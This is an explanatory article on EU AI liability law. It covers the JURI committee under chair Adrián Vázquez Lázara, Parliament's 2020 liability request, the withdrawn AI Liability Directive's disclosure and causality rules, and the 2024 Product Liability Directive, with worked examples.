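# Adrián Vázquez Lázara, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee and the AI Liability Directive

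## Vázquez Lázara, the Legal Affairs Committee and Parliament's 2020 request for AI liability rules

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law that would have made it easier for people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems to win compensation in national courts. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal on 28 September 2022. EU lawmakers never adopted it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the text.

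The European Parliament referred the file to its Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), whose remit includes civil law. Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of the European Parliament (MEP), chaired JURI from February 2020 to June 2024. In October 2020, well before the Commission proposed the directive, Parliament acted on a JURI report and asked for a law considerably stricter than the Commission's eventual draft.

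### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Suppose a delivery robot veers across a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's hip. A courier company runs the robot, a manufacturer built it, a software firm trained the program that recognises obstacles, and a mapping firm sends it new data every night. The pedestrian would ordinarily seek compensation under fault-based liability, which requires her to prove that a particular defendant breached a duty of care and that this breach caused her injury. She can easily show that her hip is broken. It is harder to prove whether the robot veered because of a bad map, poor training or a skipped inspection, and the software may leave no trace that even an expert can read.

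The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the resolution that grew out of JURI's report, states that the opacity of some systems could make it "extremely expensive or even impossible" to identify who controlled the risk, or which code, input or data caused the harm. It adds that many systems depend on outside data and other connected systems, and that some keep changing after sale through updates and self-learning.

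The burden of proof is the duty to convince the court of a disputed fact, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a fault-based claim, the victim normally bears it. Legislators can ease this burden with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court treats as proved until the defendant disproves it. If the law presumed fault in the robot case, the courier company would have to show that it had maintained and supervised the machine properly.

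Strict liability goes further by making the defendant pay for damage caused by a risk under its control, whether or not it was careless. The courier company would be liable even if it had maintained the robot perfectly. Many national laws already apply this rule to cars, hazardous activities and animals. The pedestrian would still have to prove that the robot injured her, but she would no longer need to find out what went wrong inside it.

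A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, or at least to include their cost in its prices. MEPs made that point in 2020, but they also worried that heavy or unclear liability would leave small firms too little room to develop new products.

### The chair and the rapporteur

Vázquez Lázara became chair on 17 February 2020, after Lucy Nethsingha left. He then belonged to Ciudadanos, a Spanish liberal party, and sat with Renew Europe, Parliament's liberal and centrist group. Two days later the Commission published a white paper on AI and a report on its implications for safety and liability, and JURI built its own work on those documents. The committee re-elected him by acclamation in 2022, and he remained chair until 16 June 2024. He has since moved to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group, and his European Parliament profile, *Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA*,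 lists him as a member for Spain's Partido Popular. He has sat on JURI again, as an ordinary member, since September 2024.

A committee chair's power is largely procedural. According to IEU Monitoring's *Adrián Vázquez Lázara re-elected as Chair of the Legal Affairs Committee*, the chair presides over meetings of the committee and of its coordinators, who act for the political groups, and represents the committee inside and outside Parliament. The chair also presides over legislative negotiations that the committee leads and has authority over voting procedure and the admissibility of amendments. These powers can affect how a file progresses, but they do not let the chair dictate the committee's decisions.

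The rapporteur is the MEP who drafts Parliament's position on a file and leads the negotiations, and so comes closest to being the position's sole author. Shadow rapporteurs follow the file for the other political groups. The rapporteur on AI liability was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the EPP group. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records in searchable form, lists Liesje Schreinemacher, a Dutch liberal, as the shadow rapporteur for Renew in 2020. Vázquez Lázara was neither the rapporteur nor a shadow rapporteur.

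On his re-election, Vázquez Lázara named the digitalisation of justice, the rule of law and sustainable corporate governance as the main drivers of the committee's coming work. He did not present AI liability as a priority of his own, but the omission means little, since the Commission had not yet published its proposal.

### What Parliament asked for in October 2020

Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to ask the Commission for a proposal. Voss followed this procedure in his draft report of 4 May 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), which combined a motion for a resolution with detailed recommendations for a regulation. The choice of a regulation mattered because it would apply directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets results that each state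 must write into its own law.

MEPs in three committees tabled 588 amendments, by Parltrack's count. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (European Parliament, 2020), a study JURI had requested, appeared in July. It recommended strict liability for whichever party could best control and manage a given risk, and favoured separate rules for different technologies. MEPs agreed that sector-specific rules were preferable in principle, but asked for a single framework covering all AI systems because they feared national laws would otherwise diverge.

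According to the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, JURI adopted the report on 1 October by 23 votes to none, with one abstention. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The requested regulation would have made the "operator" liable. A frontend operator has a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation, as the courier company does in the robot example. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support. The mapping firm might qualify as one, unless the Product Liability Directive, the EU's 1985 law on defective products, already covered it. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst had developed the underlying ideas on operator liability, according to the University of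 Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* (2020).

If a system had several operators, each would owe the victim the whole sum, and any that paid could then recover a share from the others in proportion to the control each had over the risk. The pedestrian could therefore sue the courier company and leave it to recover the mapping firm's share.

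How much a claimant had to prove would depend on the type of AI system. Parliament called a system high-risk if its autonomous operation had a significant potential to harm people at random and beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. (The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety and transparency, later defined the term differently, based on listed uses such as recruitment.) An annex to the regulation would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

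Operators of the listed systems would be strictly liable, even if they had exercised due diligence. They would have to carry liability insurance, much as motorists do. According to the European Parliament's summary of the resolution, compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or harm to a person's health or physical integrity, and at €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Victims would have 30 years to bring a claim for bodily injury and 10 years for property damage or economic loss.

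For every other AI system, liability would remain fault-based, but the operator would have to pay for any harm unless it could prove that it was not at fault.

The pedestrian's chance of compensation depended on whether delivery robots were on the high-risk list. If they were, she would be nearly certain of payment up to the ceiling. If they were not, the courier company could defeat her claim by proving it had taken care, and she would have to look for another defendant along the supply chain. MEPs accepted that high-risk AI was still rare, so the weaker rule would probably have governed most cases at first. The ceilings could also limit compensation, since lifelong care for a badly injured young person can cost more than €2 million.

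Parliament also declined to give AI systems legal personality, which would have allowed a victim to sue the system itself. It reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so the law can hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

The resolution did not bind the Commission. The Commission cited Parliament's request in the explanatory text of its 2022 proposal, but it chose a directive instead of a regulation. It also kept liability fault-based, helping claimants with evidence and causation instead of making operators strictly liable.

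### Amendments and statements under Vázquez Lázara's name

Vázquez Lázara's own view of liability is harder to establish. Parltrack lists 81 amendments each to Voss's report for him and Javier Nart, a Spanish colleague in the Renew group. MEPs from the same group often sign amendments together, and some Renew members clearly did so here, since three of the amendments in Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2020/2014(INL)* (2020) have the same numbers as Nart's. The equal totals suggest that Vázquez Lázara co-signed Nart's amendments but do not prove it, so Nart's amendments are safer evidence of where Renew members stood than of Vázquez Lázara's own position.

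Many of the amendments in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)* change a single word. Voss had made the "deployer" liable, meaning the person who decides on the use of the system, and Nart changed this to "operator". Voss's draft kept the backend operator out of the new regulation and treated it like a producer. Under Nart's wording, a victim could also pursue a company that kept directing the system remotely. Parliament's final definition of a frontend operator matches Nart's phrase almost word for word, though other MEPs may have proposed the same language.

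Nart left the two main rules of Voss's scheme unchanged, with strict liability for high-risk systems and a presumption of fault for the rest. He asked for a careful impact assessment before any further legislative step, and for a "strictly proportionate approach" that would let small firms and start-ups develop. The resolution included both requests. He also wanted victims to have a right to full compensation, which is hard to reconcile with fixed caps on compensation. He warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would produce uniform policies at excessive prices, and he wanted the Commission to work with insurers on better data and models.

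The group's public position was similar. Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) backed strict liability for a limited set of high-risk applications, identified in advance, with compulsory insurance so that victims would be compensated. Schreinemacher, an MEP, spoke for the group on the report.

Vázquez Lázara's record is clearer on two related files, although colleagues may have co-signed those amendments as well. Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)* concerns JURI's report on an ethical framework for AI, whose rapporteur was the Spanish socialist Iban García del Blanco. The amendments would have limited the framework to high-risk technologies on an exhaustive list that could be reviewed every six months. The draft called for a new European agency for AI, but the amendments would have asked the Commission to consider giving the task to an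 existing body, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency or the European Ombudsman.

They were stricter about governments' use of AI. One amendment called for "the utmost precaution" with technologies that can replace decisions by public authorities, especially in justice and law enforcement. Another would have had member states use such tools only when there was thorough evidence that they were trustworthy, and with human verification where fundamental liberties were at stake.

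The same concern appears in Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2013(INI)* (2020), which lists his amendments to a report on military and civil uses of AI and its use by the state. In the paragraph on courts, an amendment changed the draft's wording so that AI would "help" judges take better decisions rather than "enable" them to. A human would take the final decision, subject to strict human verification and due process. Public authorities would have to ensure effective human oversight of any system capable of producing biased decisions that harmed citizens' rights. A person subject to a decision based solely or largely on AI output would be told so and could contest it. Under a further amendment, human verification and due process would be required in cross-border family cases, such as international child abductions.

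Together, these amendments reflect concern about burdening companies and even greater concern about letting the state delegate its decisions to machines. They come closest to addressing liability in a paragraph of the ethics file that would let anyone seek redress against an unfavourable decision by a high-risk system. This redress might only mean reversing the decision. The paragraph does not specify who would compensate an injured person or what that person would have to prove.

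On 5 March 2024 Vázquez Lázara hosted a forum in Parliament on legal safeguards for applying the AI Act. He called the EU's framework pioneering and a significant step towards global standards, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *European Parliament hosts forum on legal safeguards for Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024). He expected the law to need periodic updates but thought a solid starting point was crucial. He said AI carried inherent risks as well as countless possibilities for human progress, and that Europe had to act quickly to avoid falling behind in innovation and competitiveness.

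Other people raised liability that day. María Emilia Adán García, dean of the Spanish Association of Registrars, stressed the importance of non-contractual liability for tools that AI manages autonomously. This kind of liability covers harm to people who have no contract with the defendant. The newspaper attributed no remark on the subject to Vázquez Lázara. No public statement by him on the 2022 directive has been found either, although the proposal was before his committee during the last part of his time as chair.

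## How the AI Liability Directive would have helped a claimant: disclosure of evidence and presumed causality

The Commission's 2022 proposal offered victims two procedural tools. Article 3 would have let national courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems. Article 4 would have let courts presume part of the causal chain between a company's fault and the harm. The right to compensation would still have come from national law, and the claimant would still have needed to establish that somebody was at fault.

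### Scope, and why the Commission chose the lighter tool

The directive would have covered non-contractual, fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Individuals and companies could have relied on it, as could heirs, insurers that had taken over a victim's claim, and organisations suing on behalf of a group. National law would have continued to define fault, causality and compensable damage. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) lists harm from discrimination and breaches of privacy among the kinds of damage a claim could concern, if national law covered them.

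The proposal set only a minimum standard. Member states could keep or introduce rules that required defendants to disprove their fault or held them strictly liable. In *AI Liability*, a policy brief for the German think tank cep, Kullas and Harta supported leaving states this freedom.

In 2020 Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission postponed the question. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an updated text that keeps the original explanatory memorandum, gives two reasons: national legal traditions differ, and AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely on the market. Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law. Within five years of that deadline, the Commission would have reviewed the directive and considered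 whether operators needed strict liability and insurance. If the directive had entered into force in 2025, the review would have been due by 2032.

Before choosing this staged approach, the Commission held a public consultation that drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate, and businesses also warned against shifting the burden of proof completely. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, which many national systems already use and which it called the "least interventionist tool" for easing that burden. It argued that a full reversal would expose those who develop and use AI to higher liability risks and might hamper innovation. The Commission said it aimed to give people harmed by AI protection equivalent to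 that of people harmed by other technologies.

### Article 3: obtaining the evidence

The AI Act requires companies to document high-risk systems and log their operation, but it gives an injured person no right to see those records. Article 3 of the directive would have let national courts order disclosure from the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, or from the deployer, which uses it professionally and which the 2022 text calls the "user". Courts could also have ordered disclosure from other companies that the AI Act treats as providers.

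Under the version of the directive that the Council of the European Union circulated in 2022, a victim could seek a court order to disclose evidence before suing anyone. She would first have to ask the company for the evidence and be refused, then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. Early disclosure could spare her the time and money of suing the wrong company.

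A claimant who had already sued would have to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant before the court could order anyone else to disclose it. The court could also order a company to preserve evidence, such as its logs, during the case.

A court could order only disclosure that was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set that could prove a breach of the AI Act. It would have to consider trade secrets and other confidential information, and could limit access to sensitive documents and hearings to a small number of people. The company would have the right to contest the order.

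If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption with evidence.

This sanction applied only to a defendant in a claim for damages. It did not apply to a company that merely refused the victim's own request, or to one that held useful records but was not a party to the case. The sanction also covered only evidence "at its disposal", so a firm that had never kept proper logs could answer that it had nothing to disclose.

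### Article 4: presuming the causal link

Harm from AI typically involves two causal links. Someone's fault influences the system's output, and that output causes the damage. Article 4 would have let the court presume the first link, but the claimant would still have had to prove the second.

In *The European AI Liability Directives*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2022) shows why the first link is hard to prove. He imagines a bank whose face-recognition software mistakes a customer for a robber. The bank automatically freezes her accounts, so she misses payments and is evicted. Only a quarter of the images used to train the software showed women. Even if the customer could prove this, she would struggle to prove that the imbalance caused her misidentification, because well-trained systems also make mistakes. Article 4 would have required the software company to disprove the connection.

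The court could apply the presumption only if three conditions were met:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output or the failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that this output or failure gave rise to the damage.

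The second condition would be easy to meet if a company ran a machine outside its permitted operating area and the accident happened there. Failure to register the machine with an authority would not meet it, since registration would hardly have changed how the machine behaved.

The remaining rules varied with the defendant.

| Defendant | Fault that could trigger the presumption | Further limit |
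|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Breach of listed AI Act duties on training data, transparency, design for human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action | No presumption if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Failure to follow the instructions for use, or use of irrelevant input data; breaches of some other duties could also count | Same limit as for providers |
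| Provider or deployer of any other system | Breach of a duty of care under EU or national law | Presumption only if the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove |
| Private user | Breach of a duty of care under EU or national law | Presumption only if the user materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or failed to set them when required and able to do so |

The defendant could always rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that something else had caused the damage. A software company might do this by running the same input through a corrected version of its system and getting the same result.

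### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an engineer applies for a job at a retailer that uses a software firm's program to score applications and automatically reject those below a threshold. She is rejected within minutes. Two men from her university course, both with weaker records, get interviews, and she suspects that the program gives women lower scores. Recruitment software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 3 of the directive would apply. The software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

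She asks both companies for the test results for male and female applicants, a description of the training data and the log of her own application. Both refuse. She can now ask a court to order disclosure without first suing either of them, but she must make her suspicion plausible, and two acquaintances are a small sample. The proposal does not specify how much evidence is enough. Hacker compares the requirement with EU anti-discrimination law, under which a claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. Even that first step often overwhelms claimants. Hacker would have required only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, and kept the stricter test for claimants who compete with the defendant and might be after its trade secrets.

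If the court finds her suspicion plausible, it can order disclosure of the records she needs. Suppose they show that the firm trained the program mostly on applications from men whom employers had hired in the past. If she then sues the firm, she must prove that this data fell short of the AI Act's quality requirements, which will probably take an expert. The court must also find it reasonably likely that the data affected her score. She has to show that the score led to her rejection, and the minutes-long turnaround is evidence of that. The court can then presume that the poor data produced the low score.

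The software firm could still win by proving that her score would have been just as low with better data, perhaps because she lacked a licence that the job required. If the firm lost, national law would determine whether she could recover anything without proving that she would have got the job, and what the missed opportunity was worth.

Suppose that, after she sues, the firm defies a court order to disclose its training records. The court would presume that the firm had breached its duty on data quality, so she would no longer need an expert to prove the breach. The firm would have to show that its data was adequate. This might help her more than receiving a large volume of technical files.

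Her claim could fall outside the directive if a recruiter had made the final decision. Recital 15, in the preamble, excludes damage that follows from a human assessment when the AI system only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human act and is no harder to prove than it would be without AI. Hacker disagrees, because the applicant would need to prove that the recruiter had supervised a complex program badly. He also points out that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the exclusion could cover many of the most important cases. A company might even have a recruiter approve the program's rejections without really reading them.

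In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone suggests that courts could have narrowed this exclusion. Drawing on the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* judgment on credit scoring, she argues that a decision substantially shaped by an AI recommendation is not truly a human assessment. The argument is sensible, but the applicant would have had to bear the cost of testing it in court.

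If the claimant sued the retailer because nobody checked the rejections, she would face a problem of timing. The check should have come after the program produced the score, so its absence could not have changed the score. Hacker concludes that the retailer could easily rebut the presumption, since Article 4 presumes only the link between the fault and the output and leaves the claimant to prove how the output led to the damage. He would have extended the presumption to the damage. The objection is weaker if the program had been rejecting women for months, because a retailer that monitored it properly might have suspended it before she applied, and then there would have been no score.

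A more basic doubt is whether the directive covered discrimination claims at all. It applied to fault-based claims, but the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that liability under the EU's anti-discrimination directives does not depend on fault. Hacker warned that, on a narrow reading, Article 4 would not apply to discrimination claims. He believed that Article 3 still would, although Article 1 of the proposal ties disclosure to fault-based claims as well. The European Commission clearly expected the directive to help, since it used AI recruitment services as an example and listed discrimination among the harms covered. An explicit provision on discrimination claims would have been safer.

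### Criticism of the two tools

Hacker considers the restriction of Article 3 to high-risk systems its biggest flaw. Someone harmed by any other AI system could still rely on the presumption of causality, but would have to prove fault without a disclosure order under the directive. When he wrote, the draft AI Act did not classify self-driving cars as high-risk, although they can injure people. Access to the courier company's records for the pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would likewise depend on whether the AI Act classified the robot as high-risk.

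The Commission defended the restriction as proportionate because the AI Act does not require operators of lower-risk systems to keep comparable records. Hacker replies that the proposed product liability rules already provided for disclosure about all kinds of AI systems, so the restriction would do little to reduce the burden on developers. This argument is strong for manufacturers but weaker for deployers, such as the courier company, which those rules generally do not cover.

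Even a successful request might leave the claimant with documents she could not use. Companies write AI Act documentation for engineers and regulators, but in a liability case a claimant, her lawyer and a judge have to read it. Hacker wanted companies to add an explanation that a lawyer experienced in technology could follow. He also wanted the disclosure duty to cover records that a company was legally required to keep but had failed to create. Because the proposed duty covered only evidence "at its disposal", a company could otherwise have escaped it through careless record-keeping.

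Proving fault would remain the most expensive step. An expert may need to search large amounts of data to determine whether a training set was representative, and the claimant must pay for this work without knowing whether it will help her. Article 4 would spare her the cost of a second expert opinion, on how the flawed data affected the output. She would still have to pay for the first, on whether the data was flawed, unless the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. That expense alone could deter a claimant with a modest loss from suing.

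Hacker proposed graduated liability rules. Operators of high-risk systems that should never cause harm, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, would be strictly liable. Rebuttable presumptions of fault and causality would apply to systems that inevitably disappoint some people because they rank and reject them, such as credit-scoring software. Recruitment software seems to belong in this group, so the engineer would not have needed to prove that the training data was poor.

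The Commission had some reason to be cautious here. Hiring software rejects most of the people it assesses, and a general presumption of fault could force its provider to defend the quality of its data against any of them. But the provider already has to document that data under the AI Act and knows far more about it than an applicant can. Presuming fault once a claimant had presented credible initial evidence of discrimination would have been a reasonable compromise, similar to the existing rule in EU anti-discrimination law.

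Frattone argues in a Verfassungsblog article that vague thresholds such as "plausibility" and "excessively difficult" could lead courts in different countries to different results, which would undermine the harmonisation the Commission wanted. On the day of publication, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected in *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022) that the new rules were too weak for services that rely on AI.

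### The July 2024 text

On 24 July 2024 the Commission's services sent national governments a version of the proposal that reflected the final AI Act. Most of the edits were technical. They replaced "user" with "deployer" and updated the article numbers in many references to the AI Act, though a few old numbers remained.

The changes for deployers were more substantial. Under the 2022 version, a deployer was at fault if it used input data that was not relevant to the system's purpose. The new text also required the data to be "sufficiently representative". It made failure to monitor the system, or to suspend it where appropriate, a separate ground of fault, whereas the earlier version had combined this with the duty to follow the instructions. An applicant could have relied on that ground against an employer that ignored months of lopsided results.

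An exemption in the final AI Act could also have made disclosure harder to obtain. Some systems used in sensitive areas are not classed as high-risk if they perform only minor or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. Hacker had warned against including such an exemption in liability law, because errors in translating or sorting documents can also do serious harm. The July text still used the AI Act's definition of high-risk systems, so it included the exemption.

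The European Commission did not change the two presumptions. Recital 15 still excluded decisions that a person made on an AI system's advice, and disclosure still applied only to high-risk systems.

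## The new Product Liability Directive, which JURI and IMCO handled together and which became law

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and a replacement for the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive on the same day. Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products even if it took every care. Lawmakers wrote that law with physical goods in mind, and it was unclear whether software counted as a product. Injured people also struggled to prove defects in complex products.

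The Commission meant the revised product rules to cover no-fault claims against manufacturers, and the AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims against anyone whose carelessness with an AI system caused harm. The pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could have sued the manufacturer under the product rules and the courier company under national fault rules, and the AI Liability Directive would have eased her burden of proof against the courier company. The Commission's draft, which the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023) reprints beside the amendments, expressly left the AI Liability Directive's rules unaffected.

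Only the product proposal became law, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853.

### The joint procedure

The proposal fell under both JURI, which deals with civil law, including compensation, and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which deals with consumer rights and the rules for selling goods across the EU. Parliament therefore used its joint committee procedure, in which two rapporteurs write a single report and both committees debate and vote on it together. The co-rapporteurs were Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of the EPP group, for JURI and Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian member of Renew, for IMCO.

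Vázquez Lázara's recorded role in the directive was small. On 26 April 2023 he and Maria Grapini, a vice-chair of IMCO, chaired a 48-minute meeting on the draft report. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2023), do not list him among the speakers. Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products* does not list him as a rapporteur or shadow rapporteur.

The committees adopted the report on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2, then voted 27 to 0 to open negotiations with the Council, which represents national governments. Anna Cavazzini, IMCO's chair, presided. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Zápis* (2023), do not list Vázquez Lázara as attending, but this is not evidence of his view of the law.

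Eugen Jurzyca, one of the two MEPs who voted against, set out his objections in a minority position with Kosma Złotowski. They argued that the 1985 law had worked well on the whole, and that the Commission had not clearly explained the scale of the problem or the net effect of its solution. They feared higher costs for businesses and consumers. The committees' report cites Commission figures that support both sides. About 60% of product liability claims succeeded between 2000 and 2016, but 53% of rejections were due to difficulties in proving a defect or its link to the damage. Neither figure includes people who were deterred from claiming.

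Negotiators reached a deal on 14 December 2023. The two committees approved it by 40 votes to 2 on 22 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). The full Parliament adopted it on 12 March by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, and the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024.

### What Parliament changed

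The committees wanted to make proof easier for victims while protecting small software firms. The final law met them partway on several points.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Committees' report | Final directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a claimant must show when full proof is excessively difficult | The product contributed to the damage, and a defect or causal link is likely | Each of these is possible | A defect or causal link is likely |
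| Small software firms | Liable like other manufacturers | Exempt if another company is liable | Liable to the victim, but a manufacturer that builds in their software can agree not to recover its costs from them |
| Lost or corrupted data | Covered unless used exclusively for work | Covered if never used for work and the loss exceeds €1,000 | Covered if never used for work, with no minimum loss |
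| Time limit for injuries that emerge slowly | 15 years | 30 years | 25 years |

The committees went further than their own rapporteurs on proof and data. In their explanatory statement, Arimont and Botoş favoured helping claimants only when a defect and its link to the damage were "highly likely", and saw no need to cover lost data. The committees also spelled out that software supplied as an online service counts as a product. In *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, the centre-left S&D group says it opposed the right's resistance to covering all types of software.

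MEPs also deleted the reference to the AI Liability Directive from the preamble. The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) omits it too. The committees kept a reference to the AI Act, which was also still under negotiation, so reluctance to cite an unfinished law does not fully explain the deletion. The change did not stop the two laws from working together, because the final directive leaves fault-based claims untouched, including those under national rules that implement other EU laws.

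### Software that changes after sale

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. Dangerous advice from a chatbot is a harder case, because the program is a product but its answer looks like information.

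A digital service counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. If the delivery robot cannot navigate without its nightly maps, and its manufacturer supplied or approved them, the pedestrian can sue both the manufacturer and the mapping firm over a defective map. Each is liable for the full amount of the damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

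Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. It also fails if the manufacturer could have supplied an update needed for safety but did not. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the robot's maker could not defend a faulty update by proving that the original version was safe.

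### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. As under the AI Liability Directive, the order must be proportionate and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant can also seek evidence from the claimant.

The rules differ from that proposal's in two main ways. They apply to every product, so a claimant does not have to show that an AI system is high-risk. But she must sue first and can obtain evidence only from the defendant, unless national law gives her more. The court can require the defendant to present complex evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from its records. This partly answers Hacker's worry that claimants would receive technical files they could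 not use.

Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume that the product is defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. A product without legally required logging equipment can qualify.
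- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

Another presumption helps claimants in technically or scientifically complex cases. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect, a causal link or both after disclosure, she only has to show that what she is trying to prove is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its design makes proof hard. The defendant can dispute that she faces such difficulties and can rebut any of the presumptions.

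This help will matter more in some countries than in others. Courts that normally demand a high degree of probability will have to accept much less. In Ireland, where civil claimants already need only show that their version is more likely than not, the difference may be small.

### A patient and faulty diagnostic software

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital buys software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The developer later releases an update that makes the program overlook small tumours. The updated program marks a patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist signs the report. Eight months later her doctors find that the cancer has spread, and she needs much harsher treatment.

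The patient has suffered a personal injury, so she can sue the developer without proving that it was careless. A second radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible would probably make her claim plausible. She could then seek the developer's test results from before and after the update. If the developer withheld them, the court would presume a defect.

If the developer disclosed them, she would still need to interpret them. No diagnostic program finds every tumour, so a single miss does not prove a defect, but a sharp rise in misses after the update would be strong evidence. She would also have to show that the miss made her condition worse, because the cancer might have spread even with prompt treatment. If either point were excessively difficult to prove, she would only have to show that it was likely.

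The radiologist's mistake would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, because Article 13 rules out a reduction when a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. The directive is more favourable to claimants here than the AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded harm that followed from a human assessment of an AI system's advice.

Her compensation would cover medical costs and lost income, as well as pain and suffering if national law allows it. Neither a contract nor national law can cap the developer's liability to her, whereas Parliament's 2020 request included caps.

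### Defences and deadlines

A company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control would not have revealed the defect. It is not enough for the company to show that it was unaware of the defect itself. A developer that can still update its software remains in control of it, so it cannot rely only on what experts knew at launch.

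This defence is hard to reconcile with the preamble's position on unexpected behaviour. An AI developer may know that its system will sometimes behave unpredictably but be unable to discover a particular fault in advance. Courts will have to decide whether knowing about the general risk defeats the defence. Member states can keep existing rules that deny the defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them. Two patients with the same injury could therefore get different results in different countries.

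A company can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or the product manufacturer's instructions. Courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install a safety update.

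Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification starts a new 10-year period, but a minor update does not.

### Who and what the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The engineer rejected by recruitment software therefore cannot claim under the directive for her lost salary or for discrimination, and Hacker's evicted bank customer would face the same obstacle.

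Medically recognised psychological harm counts as personal injury. A rejected applicant diagnosed with depression might therefore try to claim compensation, but she would have to persuade a court that the software was unsafe and not merely unfair.

The directive provides compensation only for harm to natural persons, although heirs, insurers and representative organisations can bring claims based on that harm. A company cannot claim when a defective robot destroys its stock. A self-employed photographer cannot claim for equipment used only for work, or for files used even partly for work.

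Those who merely use AI are also generally not liable under the directive. The patient would need another legal basis, such as negligence under national law, to sue the hospital, as would the pedestrian to sue the courier company. A user becomes liable as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, presents a product as its own, or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that built its own diagnostic program could therefore be liable for defects in it.

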